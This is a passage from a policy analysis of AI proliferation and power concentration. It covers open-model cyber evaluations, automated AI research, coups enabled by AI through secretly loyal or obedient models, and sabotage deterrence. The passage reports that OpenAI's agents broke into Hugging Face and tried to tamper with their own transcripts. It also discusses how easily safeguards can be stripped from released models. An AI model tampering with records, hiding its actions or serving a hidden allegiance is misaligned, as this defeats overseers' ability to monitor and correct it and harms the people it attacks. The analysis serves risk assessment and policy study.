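AISI treats the simulated attack as weaker evidence because it has few such tests, and they include no active defenders. It also warns that the results do not predict whether open models will match the large jump in cyber ability that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

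An early indication came from Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI launched on 16 July. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) recalls that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said in May that China was 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Axios took Kimi K3's strong results on general benchmarks as a sign of how quickly such a lead can shrink. In cyber tests, however, Kimi K3 trailed the best US models. UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, found that it completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, against 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best US models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). In a separate test of 41 known software flaws, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, while the best models did so for about 20 of the flaws.

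The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* (2026) suggests that distillation may explain this. Nobody has tested the idea, but it could be right, because a closed model that refuses to help with cyberattacks gives a distiller few examples to learn from. Kimi K3 still completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. So open models may be falling further behind the best closed models while still acquiring abilities that only a few closed models had months earlier.

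All these lags are much shorter than the cost formula predicts. A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute should be about two years behind if g is 3. For falling costs alone to explain a lag of six months, g would have to be 100. The difference is presumably due partly to copied methods and distillation, and partly to benchmarks that overstate how close the followers are. The formula is best read as an estimate of how long an actor would wait if it had to train everything itself. In practice, the warning time is closer to the lag of the best-funded developer that releases its weights.

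### Dangerous uses of small models

The largest open models can be downloaded, but running them requires expensive hardware. Smaller models keep improving, though. In *Small models, big threats*, a RAND position paper, Puri (2026) examined benchmark results for more than 5,000 open models and found that the model size needed for a given score had fallen about tenfold in a year. This finding concerns the cost of running a model more than the cost of training it, so it is not an estimate of g. The score used was also a modest 35 percent, while the best model on the list scored 52 percent.

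Puri then estimated the hardware needed for several kinds of harmful campaign, including disinformation, voice-cloning fraud and deepfakes. He took the scale of each from a real case and measured how much computing power models with fewer than 30 billion parameters would need to produce the text, images and audio. Ten older data-centre chips, which together cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, would be enough for any of the campaigns. Ordinary business and academic uses of AI needed more computing power than the campaigns did, so a limit low enough to stop the campaigns would also stop a lot of legitimate work.

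The study estimates what such campaigns would need, not whether they would succeed, and Puri acknowledges that nobody has fully shown that models this small are good enough. The campaigns are also direct misuse, and far less destructive than the attacks that worry DeepMind. But they do show that for some harms the access effect is already complete, and hardware is no longer much of an obstacle. Running a research-capable model and its experiments would take far more hardware.

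### Whether secrecy would stop the spread

One objection is that frontier companies keep their best methods secret, so if automated research happens mostly inside these companies, its gains might stay there too. Epoch AI takes this possibility seriously. Frontier companies can run more copies of the best models to speed up their own research, which could widen their lead even if the gap in compute stays the same. They could also keep their most capable models to themselves or to selected customers, so that others could not query the models to distil them.

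Secrets have not lasted long so far. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, open models took more than a year to match GPT-4, but a capable open reasoning model appeared only four months after OpenAI's o1-preview, although it did not fully catch up. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up?* describes a repeating cycle in which one company jumps ahead and others work out what it did, copy it and close the gap. However, those companies were selling the models, so this record is weaker evidence about methods that a company uses only internally.

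A wider lead would not by itself keep a dangerous ability from spreading, because other actors could do serious harm once they reached the necessary level, however far ahead the leader was by then. If outsiders learn of each improvement a year late, the formula adds a year to the warning. An actor with a tenth of the leader's budget would then wait 3.1 years at g = 3, or 2.0 years at g = 9. Secrecy accounts for about a third of the first wait and half of the second, so it matters relatively more as research speeds up.

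Secrecy can delay the spread of dangerous capabilities, but it can also keep governments from using that time to prepare. If a company discovers a dangerous capability in a model it uses only internally and tells no one, governments may first learn of it when a less careful developer releases a model that has it. Pilz and colleagues therefore want leading developers to tell governments what they know about their models' dangerous capabilities, which a company can do without publishing the methods behind them.

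## The view that the best-resourced actors are the greater danger

Some people think the greater danger comes from those who already hold the strongest models and the most compute: leading companies, the executives and insiders who control their systems, and powerful states. In their view, automated research mainly helps these actors, and a company that keeps its best research methods secret still has those methods. If they are right, a policy aimed at terrorists and criminals would guard against the weaker actors and might strengthen the stronger ones.

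Proponents of this view agree with the proliferation argument that a research-capable model would be unusually dangerous in the wrong hands, and that a small group could do terrible damage with one. But they think the best-resourced actors could most easily get through the chain of access, labour, construction and timing. An executive at the company that trained the model already has the weights, hardware and staff, whereas a thief would have to steal the weights, find hardware and manage without the company's staff.

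The main uncertainty about such people is their intent. Few people hold these positions, and most presumably don't want to seize power, but any who tried would have a much better chance of succeeding than a terrorist. Those who tried might not think of themselves as malicious. For example, a government could give very few people control of AI, sincerely believing that this would protect the country.

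### How a lead could widen

More compute lets an automated laboratory run both more AI researchers and more experiments. Chan and colleagues calculate that once AI does all the research, a developer's automated workforce would grow 100-fold within months or years, even at today's pace of efficiency gains. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow 100-fold.

Their growth model, in which better software supplies more research labour, also shows what happens to two unequal rivals. Suppose two companies start with equally good software and one has twice the compute. Write C for compute, so that research labour is proportional to C × A:

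dA/dt = A^(1−β) × (C × A)^λ

The table assumes that the leader's software first doubles in quality after 4.5 months and that r, the ratio λ/β, is 1.4. Both are close to the values Chan and colleagues used. The second row halves λ, in case extra researchers add less than estimated.

| λ | Leader's software after a year | Rival's software after a year | Leader's advantage in research labour |
|---|---|---|---|
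| 1.4 | 13 times its starting quality | 2 times | From 2 times to 13 times |
| 0.7 | 8 times its starting quality | 3 times | From 2 times to 5 times |

So a modest advantage in compute could become a large one in a year. If r is below 1, the advantage still grows at first but then levels off. The calculation leaves out copying, which has kept followers close until now. It also leaves out any shortage of compute for experiments.

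That shortage might prevent runaway progress altogether. The limited data suggest that a software-driven explosion is impossible if useful experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, though Chan and colleagues say nobody knows whether they must. If they must, only large actors can afford the experiments, so the compute limits that weaken the prediction of explosive growth also support the claim that the best-resourced actors benefit most.

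A better objection is that rivals can copy the leaders. Leading open models have recently trailed the best closed ones by only a few months. But that lag would matter much more if research sped up. At the tenfold pace in Chan and colleagues' projection, a rival four months behind would be more than three years behind at today's rate of progress.

### Progress that outsiders cannot see

Frontier AI companies currently have to sell access to their models to pay for the next ones, so outsiders get to see roughly what the models can do. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a report by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describes how "winner takes all" incentives could change this. A company whose model greatly speeds up research may gain more by using it to build a successor than by selling it, particularly if customers include rivals who would train their own models on its outputs.

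Apollo fears that a company that automates its AI research could accumulate power without anyone outside detecting or restraining it. Competitors and journalists would notice a company recruiting thousands more scientists, but they are much less likely to notice it running thousands more copies of a model. Outsiders can see a large data centre, but they can't tell whether its chips are being used to answer customers' questions or to train the next model.

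Testing a model shortly before its public release does little about this. In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, argues that this approach suits products such as cars and toys, which mainly endanger their buyers, but is not enough for AI. A company's secret use of a model could harm people who never become its customers, and a test just before release would come too late to protect them.

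### Power without other people's cooperation

The fullest account of how someone might exploit such a position is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. They start from the fact that nobody seizes a country alone. A would-be dictator needs soldiers, officials and technicians, any of whom may refuse, resign or warn others. AI that could do these people's jobs would remove that obstacle. Davidson and colleagues identify three risk factors:

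- **Singular loyalty.** A head of state or a company's leader replaces people with AI systems that obey the leader personally instead of the law or the institution.
- **Secret loyalty.** Someone with access to training builds a hidden allegiance into a model. Other organisations, perhaps including the armed forces, then adopt it without knowing whom it serves.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people have sole use of AI that is exceptionally good at things such as cyberattacks, weapons development, persuasion and strategy.

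Automated research most directly affects exclusive access, because it could give one project a large lead that fewer employees know about. It could also make secret loyalty last longer, because a secretly loyal model that helps train its successor might pass the loyalty on.

Chan and colleagues similarly argue that checks on power work only while no actor can "vastly out-think and out-execute the others". They suggest that people with privileged or secret access to frontier systems could threaten institutions by persuading key decision-makers one by one. In the longer run, if a government automated its main functions, a seizure of power would require fewer people's cooperation. Their agreement with *AI-Enabled Coups* is not independent support, though, because they cite it on this point and Davidson co-wrote both papers.

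Nobody has carried out a coup of this kind, and the argument depends on AI that is both very capable and reliably obedient. Current systems are not reliably obedient. In the Hugging Face breach, for example, OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with their own transcripts. A leader who replaced an army with such systems would take a considerable risk. Chan and colleagues also note that AI may become superhuman in a few fields long before it does so generally, and that even then experiments, supply chains and regulation could slow the development of new technologies. Turning a research lead into physical power might take years, which could give rivals or governments time to respond.

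### Why rival states might act first

States could react before anyone had such power, simply because they expected a rival to get it. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two advantages a state might gain from superhuman AI. "Subnuclear dominance" would let it subdue opponents without disturbing nuclear deterrence, for example with a cyberweapon that suddenly disabled a country's infrastructure. A "strategic monopoly" would upset the nuclear balance. For example, systems that could locate every submarine and mobile missile launcher might let one state disarm another.

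A state that expects its rival to gain a strategic monopoly has a reason to act while it still can. Hendrycks and colleagues base Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, their idea of deterrence by sabotage, on this fear, and they believe superpowers are already approaching this kind of deterrence. The sabotage could range from covert cyberattacks on training runs to physical strikes on data centres.

Sabotage can work as a deterrent only if each state can tell what the other is doing. A state that cannot see a rival's research project may overlook a real bid for dominance or attack a harmless project. Automated research makes both errors more likely, because the dangerous change may be in software running on computers the other state already knows about. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore recommend openness about data centres and clear rules about escalation, and they also recommend building the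 centres far from cities. Chan and colleagues add that states should decide in advance whether and how to deter a rival from scaling up automated research, and should rehearse such crises in war games.

The strength of the temptation depends largely on how fast a lead grows. A state is more likely to wait and negotiate if it expects to catch up within a few years than if it believes, rightly or wrongly, that a rival will be out of reach in six months.

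### When security concentrates power

Non-proliferation policy tries to keep research-capable models away from outsiders, but the measures that prevent theft can also make it harder to discover what a company or government is doing with its own model. An employee who is forbidden to discuss a project outside a small team will find it hard to warn anyone else about it, and officials can treat a whistleblower as a leaker.

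The highest levels of security may also involve the state. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites RAND's finding that companies may be unable to stop theft by determined states without government help. It examines what could happen if the US government went much further and had artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at all mental work, developed in a single project under its control. The government might do this through the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct supplies needed for national defence. If the project took most of the available compute, nobody else could train a frontier model, even without a formal ban. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that lawyers and officials dispute whether this is feasible, and she takes no position on whether centralisation is wise.

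Such a project could protect model weights from spies very well and still be the worst outcome for someone worried about concentrated power. It would end the competition between companies that now gives each an imperfect view of the others. It might also alarm foreign rivals more than several competing companies do.

Open release is a weak remedy by this view's own reasoning. If the advantage comes mainly from compute, a university with a copy of the weights has the same model as the leader but can run only a tiny fraction as many automated researchers. Open release also gives terrorist groups the model. Institutions can still act as a check without equal power. For example, a court or newspaper could use a fairly good model to search government records for abuses, even if the government had a better one. Chan and colleagues want citizens and civil society to have timely access to systems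 capable of such work. A developer could provide this access through an online service and keep the weights secure.

The conflict therefore arises partly because people often treat keeping weights secure and keeping capabilities secret as the same thing. A company can secure its weights and still tell several independent bodies what its models can do and how it uses them. Davidson and colleagues themselves favour strong information security, because an intruder might plant a secret loyalty in a model instead of stealing it. Some conflict remains, because a foreign intelligence service could recruit inspectors who can examine a model closely, and an online service for civil society gives distillers another source of outputs to train on.

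### Checks on those who hold the models

*AI Behind Closed Doors* recommends that companies extend their safety frameworks to internal use, set rules for which staff and systems may use a model and for what purposes, and share selected information with governments. These would be improvements, but a company's internal rules offer little protection against the executives who can change them.

Chan and colleagues suggest that independent evaluators could test a system before the company uses it internally, or work permanently inside the company, as US nuclear regulators' inspectors do at power plants. An evaluator inside the company could see what the automated researchers were working on and who was directing them, which a test of the finished model would not show. Chan and colleagues also recognise that governments could abuse oversight powers, for instance by slowing research at every company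 except a favoured one. Evaluators who answer only to the head of government would be a poor safeguard against abuse by that person.

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes building checks into a government project. Congress would give a board of technical experts binding authority over decisions such as training a new model or widening an AI system's permissions. The board would also set limits on what automated researchers may do, with oversight increasing as they speed up the work. Technical staff could trigger an emergency pause. They could also dissent anonymously through a formal channel, with a representative speaking for them.

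Warnings would have to travel fast, and Hastings-Woodhouse's model for this is CRITIC, a US system for urgent intelligence. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time for critical reports to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under one. Faster warnings to the president help if the danger comes from a foreign thief or a misbehaving model, but not if the president is the one misusing the project. She asks for a plan to deal with internal power grabs, but assigns it to the division that handles foreign adversaries. The plan would probably be safer with a body outside the project, such as a congressional committee with its own technical staff.

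Secret loyalties require a different kind of check, because a model could behave perfectly until the person or group it secretly serves needs it. Davidson and colleagues want auditors to look for such loyalties and governments to buy AI from several providers, so that one compromised model could not control everything. Auditors would need to examine the training data and code as well as the model's behaviour. There is already a lot of this material, and automated research will add to it faster than people can read it. Auditors could use AI to help, but Chan and colleagues regard reliable oversight by AI as an unsolved problem, and if the tools came from the company under audit, auditors would have to consider whether the tools had secret loyalties too.

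## The view that automated research adds little for malicious actors

Sceptics doubt that automated research would give criminals or terrorists much that they lack today. They argue that attackers have more direct options than AI research, that physical obstacles remain, that comparable models are already public, and that defences can adapt in time. Together, these arguments support strengthening defences at the targets of attacks instead of restricting AI research or open models.

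### Research as a detour

An attacker who controls a capable model can use it to attack immediately. Using it for AI research first takes time, hardware and money, may produce nothing, and gives the police longer to notice. On this argument, a sensible attacker would avoid indirect misuse.

Using current models directly is a fairly attractive option for malicious actors. *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) says that existing models can already mount sophisticated cyberattacks and create convincing fake content, and that skilled users can run open models without restrictions. Such users have little reason to build another model unless the existing ones can't do the job. Automated research might also fail. *At a glance*, a list of essays by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, includes one from August 2026 on early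 evidence, from two case studies, that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research.

But an attacker may not need open-ended research. Rescorla puts the cost of a model's initial training at tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, while further training of an existing model is relatively cheap. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the best-known statement of the sceptical view, Narayanan and Kapoor warn that if developers make their models useless for finding software flaws, defenders will lose a valuable tool but "motivated adversaries can train their own AI tools". They offer this as an argument against restricting models in this way, but it also implies that attackers will train their own tools when they can't use developers' models.

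The detour argument also assumes that whoever builds the model carries out the attacks. A group could alter a model once, remove its safeguards and pass copies to many attackers. CFG points out that removing the safeguards from a released model takes little money or effort. Suppose that building a better attack model costs as much as 20 attacks and halves the cost of each later one. The builder would recover the expense after 40 attacks, so a criminal marketplace with hundreds of customers would gain from building the model, while someone planning a single attack would lose money.

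This reply is weaker than it looks, because attackers who can already remove safeguards cheaply don't need a research-capable model to do it. Automated research would help them only with harder changes, such as giving a model a skill its developer left out. The detour argument is therefore persuasive about a lone attacker who can download a good enough model, but much less persuasive about a supplier whose customers want something no public model can do.

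### Physical obstacles and the biology trial

A research-capable model produces software, but some attacks require much more than software. Narayanan and Kapoor note that a biological attack also requires materials, specialised equipment and tacit knowledge, meaning practical skill that is hard to learn from written instructions. Better AI would not supply the materials or equipment, and researchers can measure how much of the tacit knowledge it supplies.

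*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether language models help novices with laboratory work. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in summer 2025. Participants worked without instruction on five tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. One group could use search engines, videos and other ordinary online sources. The other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

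The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The difference was not statistically significant. These models had outperformed experts on written tests of biological knowledge, but evidently gave novices little practical help.

The participants' experience suggests why. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, probably because watching someone work teaches manual technique better than text does. In the DNA assembly task, the models often suggested incorrect sequences and materials, and novices may not have known enough to spot the errors. Participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells, the only task with enough successes to check for a link.

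The trial could have missed a real effect of AI. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it, but so few people succeeded that the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the chance of success by three-quarters or more than doubled it.

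Other measures favoured the AI group. More of its members succeeded at growing cells (69 against 55 percent, just short of statistical significance), and they did so about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more people in the AI group reached the step. After seeing the low completion rates, Hong and colleagues devised an analysis that pooled all five tasks. It estimates that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range is 0.74 to 2.62, and a modest benefit is the most likely reading.

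We can infer even less from the trial about later models. The models it used are now more than a year old, and Hong and colleagues caution against treating the result as an estimate of "worst-case frontier risk". They expect people to get better at using AI, and mention newer biology systems that make fewer errors in analysing sequences. They also suggest that trained researchers may gain more than novices because trained researchers can recognise a wrong answer. However, the trial was easier than reality in one respect, because participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory.

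The trial also tested only direct misuse, because no one in it used AI to build other AI. An actor with automated research might build a specialised model that no longer gave wrong sequences, removing one of the obstacles the novices faced. Such a model would help much less with poor manual skills or a supplier who refused an order.

Experts disagree about how far skill at AI research would carry over to other fields. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop of researchers, forecasters and policy specialists. Some participants thought it obvious that a system able to automate AI research would be good at many other things. Others expected it to need expensive new data for each field. The answer depends on how much data the system needs to learn a new task, and on whether the field requires slow trial and error, with each experiment building on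 the last. Simulations or automated laboratories might speed up some of that trial and error, but nobody yet knows in which fields.

Whether or not the physical argument holds for biology, it gives little reassurance about cyberattacks, because an AI agent can carry out most or all of the steps itself. The argument limits the kinds of harm that automated research could soon make easier, but gives no reason to think there are none.

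### Marginal risk and its critics

*AI as Normal Technology* expects bioterrorists to find some use for language models, as people in most fields do. Narayanan and Kapoor say this makes bioterrorism no more an AI risk than an internet risk, since information about bioweapons is already widely available online. The underlying comparison is a subtraction:

marginal risk = expected harm with the model − expected harm without it

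If anyone can already download a comparable model, someone who stole a company's model would gain almost nothing, and the company would mainly inconvenience its honest customers by withholding it.

The argument is sound for a model that has public equivalents, but it doesn't cover the first model capable of research, which would probably be ahead of everything public. It is also hard to tell whether a model has public equivalents. A developer can test whether its model and a public one answer the same dangerous questions, but two models that do equally well on that test may differ greatly in what someone could build with them.

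A more general problem arises when every developer reasons this way in turn. Suppose that each new release adds 5 percent to the expected harm from the models already public. Each developer can truthfully say that its own release makes little difference, yet after n releases:

expected harm = starting harm × 1.05ⁿ

Twenty releases multiply the harm by about 2.7, and 50 by about 11. Nobody decides to accept the elevenfold increase as a whole, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. If automated research doubled the pace of releases, the harm would grow by the same amount in half the time.

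When one company publishes a model of a kind that another has withheld, the more cautious company can cite the release as a reason to relax its precautions. Google DeepMind's framework already allows this.

Sceptics can answer that the subtraction is still correct. If 19 developers are going to publish anyway, the twentieth achieves little by refusing, and blaming it for the total would be unfair. That is true, but developers deciding individually can't control the total, so someone has to set a limit for all of them. One remedy is to fix the baseline, for example by comparing every new model with what people could do on a certain date. CFG proposes a tiered system in which developers may openly release more capable models only after showing that they can manage the risks. It wants government AI safety institutes to develop the thresholds and tests. Such a limit would work only if the developers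 most willing to publish accepted it, and CFG acknowledges that safety practices remain voluntary and vary widely between companies.

The calculation also assumes that defences stay the same. If defenders reduced the harm from existing models by 5 percent between releases, total risk would barely change. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want policymakers to judge the balance between offence and defence in each field, not only what attackers could do.

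### Whether defences have time to adapt

*AI as Normal Technology* is best known for predicting that AI will change society over decades, because companies have to turn a new capability into products, reorganise their work around it and satisfy regulators. In a 2026 Persuasion interview, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan says such bottlenecks delay AI's effects, "both good and bad". A reader could easily conclude that society will also have decades to prepare for misuse.

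Narayanan and Kapoor apply their argument about slow adoption to jobs, not to misuse, as they explain in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, their May 2026 reply to the writer Derek Thompson. An attacker doesn't have to reorganise a company before causing harm. Their argument about misuse depends instead on whether a capability helps attackers or defenders more, and on how well society prepares. Slow adoption may even help attackers, because a hospital has to budget for a new security tool, test it and train its staff, while a criminal group can switch to a new model the day it comes out.

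Proponents of this view cite the history of software security as their main evidence that defenders can keep up. For years, fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of odd inputs until something breaks, have found flaws on a scale no human could match. Anyone, including attackers, could download them, yet they became a core tool of defence. Defenders know their own systems better than attackers do and can repair a flaw before anyone exploits it. Google has since added language models to its fuzzing tools and found problems that earlier methods missed.

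Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the same history includes a period when attackers had a great advantage. When malicious programs first spread across the internet on their own, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping and search sites. If AI caused another such period, the eventual recovery would do little to help those attacked during it. Rescorla thinks one may have begun. He says AI-assisted hacking currently favours attackers and may continue to do so for some time.

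Events in 2026 have weakened the sceptics' position on this point. A month after Anthropic launched Mythos in April, TechCentral reported that some cybersecurity specialists considered the alarm about its hacking abilities overblown. That summer, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and attacked other services. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, published in September, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) now call it plausible that advances in AI agents will upset the balance in cybersecurity, and they consider the evidence strong enough to justify urgent action. They also admit that they underestimated how quickly AI could improve in some fields while remaining poor in others, and that they trusted companies too much to take basic precautions.

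They still think that AI's dangers will become visible gradually. The agents' misbehaviour drew wide attention while they were far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they did. This is fair evidence about agents inside large companies, because victims and investigators published what they found, but it is weaker evidence about a malicious group that does research on its own hardware, because nobody would publicly report its failed experiments. Automated research would also leave less time to respond, as Toner and colleagues warn.

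### Strengthening defences where attacks land

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to focus on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, instead of trying to restrict powerful AI to a small number of actors. Their example is phishing, the use of fake messages to steal passwords. An attacker may ask a model to summarise someone's public profile and then to write a persuasive email. Neither request is harmful in itself, and the model cannot distinguish fraud from marketing. Email filters, secure browsers and staff training can stop the attack even if the model cannot make that distinction.

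Indirect misuse makes this reasoning more persuasive, because requests for help with training code reveal even less about their purpose. A check on orders for synthetic DNA works equally well whether the buyer relied on a chatbot, a home-made model or a textbook. Narayanan and Kapoor, in their reply to Thompson, also recommend tracking dangerous materials, paying people to report software flaws, and using AI to test the security of schools, hospitals and power grids.

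Narayanan and Kapoor regard non-proliferation as a poor substitute. Nuclear controls work as well as they do because weapons need enriched uranium, but the main techniques for building AI are widely known, and there is no comparable bottleneck. Serious enforcement would mean restricting open models and perhaps even paid access to closed ones. If governments relied on non-proliferation and someone then leaked the weights or found a much cheaper way to train models, the main defence would fail at once. But they don't oppose every restriction. They call chip export controls a modest measure, and accept that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare.

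Opponents of this view can accept all the proposed defences and still favour restrictions. Defenders have to know roughly what they are preparing for, which is difficult if attackers can keep building systems with new abilities. Narayanan and Kapoor cautiously support open release as a way to spread defensive tools, but concede that it could make a future superintelligent AI harder to control. They advise governments to be ready to change course if AI develops differently than expected. A government can lift a restriction that proves unnecessary, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

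Resilience is also hard to deliver because it needs legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies and private organisations. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the US federal government has a poor record on all of these. They argue that defences should be the priority if restrictions can delay the spread of a capability by only a few months. But a few months would be enough to repair many known software flaws, though not to modernise a hospital system.

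## Can actors without a frontier company's computing power use automated research?

Suppose a small group has a model that can do AI research, but only a few hundred AI chips, no large private datasets and nobody who has trained a frontier model. People who worry about proliferation think automated labour could make up for much of what the group lacks, because good researchers find methods that need less computing power, create their own training data and waste fewer experiments. Others think the group would soon have far more ideas than it could test, and that without experts it would often test the wrong ones.

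### How much research AI systems do today

Anthropic estimates that the share of its research done by AI with only high-level human supervision rose from less than 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so this is not an independent measurement. Agents also still often need help. According to OpenAI's figures from September, people had to intervene in more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks its agents completed successfully.

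A small group would probably get less out of the same models than a frontier company would, partly because amateurs would be worse at choosing tasks for them. Toner and colleagues point out that researchers at frontier companies know their models well enough to choose suitable tasks, and that the companies develop new models partly with AI research in mind. One successful researcher at their workshop said that a model could do in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours, but only on well-chosen tasks.

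The answer also depends on which parts of research AI can do. Toner and colleagues distinguish engineering tasks, such as writing code and fixing bugs, from scientific tasks, such as forming hypotheses and deciding which experiments should get compute. Most tests cover engineering tasks. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that existing benchmarks provide little evidence of how well AI generates and prioritises research ideas.

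In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model for tabular data receives data unlike its training data. The agents had six days, $3,000 for running the model, separate credits for experiments, and full access to the web. One of each original paper's authors then graded the agents' version as a conference reviewer would.

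The agents did almost all the engineering on their own. They repaired crashing rented machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished papers, and the only technical fault people had to fix was a bug in the agent software. Both human experts who reviewed the papers still rejected them, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with sensible ideas that were close to those of the original authors, but dropped them after small and weak tests. One agent planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five hours. A copy of the model reviewed the drafts and never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the same objections as the human experts, but the agents responded by adding caveats to their claims instead of changing the research.

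Both agents failed because of poor judgment, not lack of money, since they spent less than half of their budget for running the model. A group without experts can't easily supply the judgment the agents lacked. A moderately competent person might have read the automated reviews and told the agents to start again, but the experiment did not test that.

The evidence is limited because Kirgis and colleagues studied only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written what they were grading. The result also supports the sceptical view of AI held by two of the team, Kapoor and Narayanan. However, the team published the reviews, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same ways in a repeat of one experiment. Newer models may do better.

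Kirgis and colleagues also say they don't know how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended research. Much of it may consist of raising a score on a fixed test, which agents already do well. In one project, agents beat the human baseline at training a small language model quickly. A threat actor who wants to improve a model at one measurable task may need little original research.

### What "returns to research effort" measures

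The growth model in the discussion of stolen weights used a ratio r to measure the returns to research effort. r is the number of times the quality of AI software doubles when total research effort doubles, so if quality quadruples, r is 2. Once AI does all the research, progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

The estimates of 1.2 to 1.9, from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), seem to favour rapid acceleration. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the papers published in computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. They then compared the growth in papers with each field's progress in software.

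These estimates therefore describe whole fields. In a field, thousands of people try different ideas on many organisations' hardware and learn from each other's results. They also use ideas from other fields. Ho and Whitfill give the example of residual connections, a design feature of today's language models that owes much to computer vision research. A small group with a thousand copies of one model has much less variety, because the copies are likely to share blind spots. The copies also compete for the same chips. The group can read what others publish, but it can't assume that doubling the number of copies will bring the gains a field gets from doubling its researchers.

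The data also come from years when compute was growing very fast, so r may credit researchers with progress that depended on more hardware. Ho and Whitfill estimate that compute accounts for about two-thirds of what frontier companies spend on research. If labour can partly replace compute, and only labour grows, then:

r with fixed compute = (1 − 2/3) × r

This correction lowers 1.2 to 0.4 and 1.9 to about 0.6, so every central estimate falls below 1. Ho and Whitfill also measured research effort by the growth of OpenAI's compute and staff instead of by papers, which implies an r of about 0.96 even before the correction. The corrected values are more relevant for a small group that can't keep buying chips.

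Ho and Whitfill don't claim to have settled the question. They call both the data and the model flawed, and some of the flaws could make the estimate of r too low. They also point out that the model puts no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once. In practice there is a limit, because even an infinite number of researchers would have to wait for experiments to finish.

### Whether the loop already sustains itself

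Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether AI progress would now keep accelerating if human staff and compute stopped growing. They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The loop sustains itself if:

r × research gain per point × points gained from better algorithms > 1

They take r to be roughly 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both been tripling each year. They estimate that capability rises by about 6.5 points each time efficiency grows 2.7-fold. Each point must then raise research productivity by at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15 percent. One point is roughly the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

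The actual gain seems to be smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive, which works out to about 9 percent for each of the 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff probably overestimated. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and even a twofold gain would be only about 4 percent per point.

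They conclude that the loop does not yet sustain itself but is getting stronger. They cite OpenAI's report that the share of its research compute used by coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. Because the inputs are so uncertain, the 15 percent threshold is only a rough guide.

The result makes it unlikely that a small group could achieve accelerating progress by leaving a current model to improve itself on a fixed set of chips. If self-improvement fades at a company with expert staff and vast data, it should fade sooner for a group without them. But the group might not need self-improvement to sustain itself, because a single large improvement in one dangerous ability could be enough.

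*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) adds another obstacle, a shortage of skilled people. It models research as interdependent tasks, some of which only people can do. Greater AI capability reduces the share of tasks that need people, while greater efficiency only lets AI do more of the work it can already do. In this model, a group with few skilled people would be short of human labour until that share became very small. The paper deliberately leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments, so it can't show whether a small group could overcome those.

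### A thousand times the labour on the same chips

How much extra labour helps depends on how easily it can replace compute. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. A high σ means that one input can easily take the place of the other, while a σ of zero means that the two are useful only in fixed proportions, like taxis and drivers. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a standard formula for this. With equal weight on compute and labour, it is:

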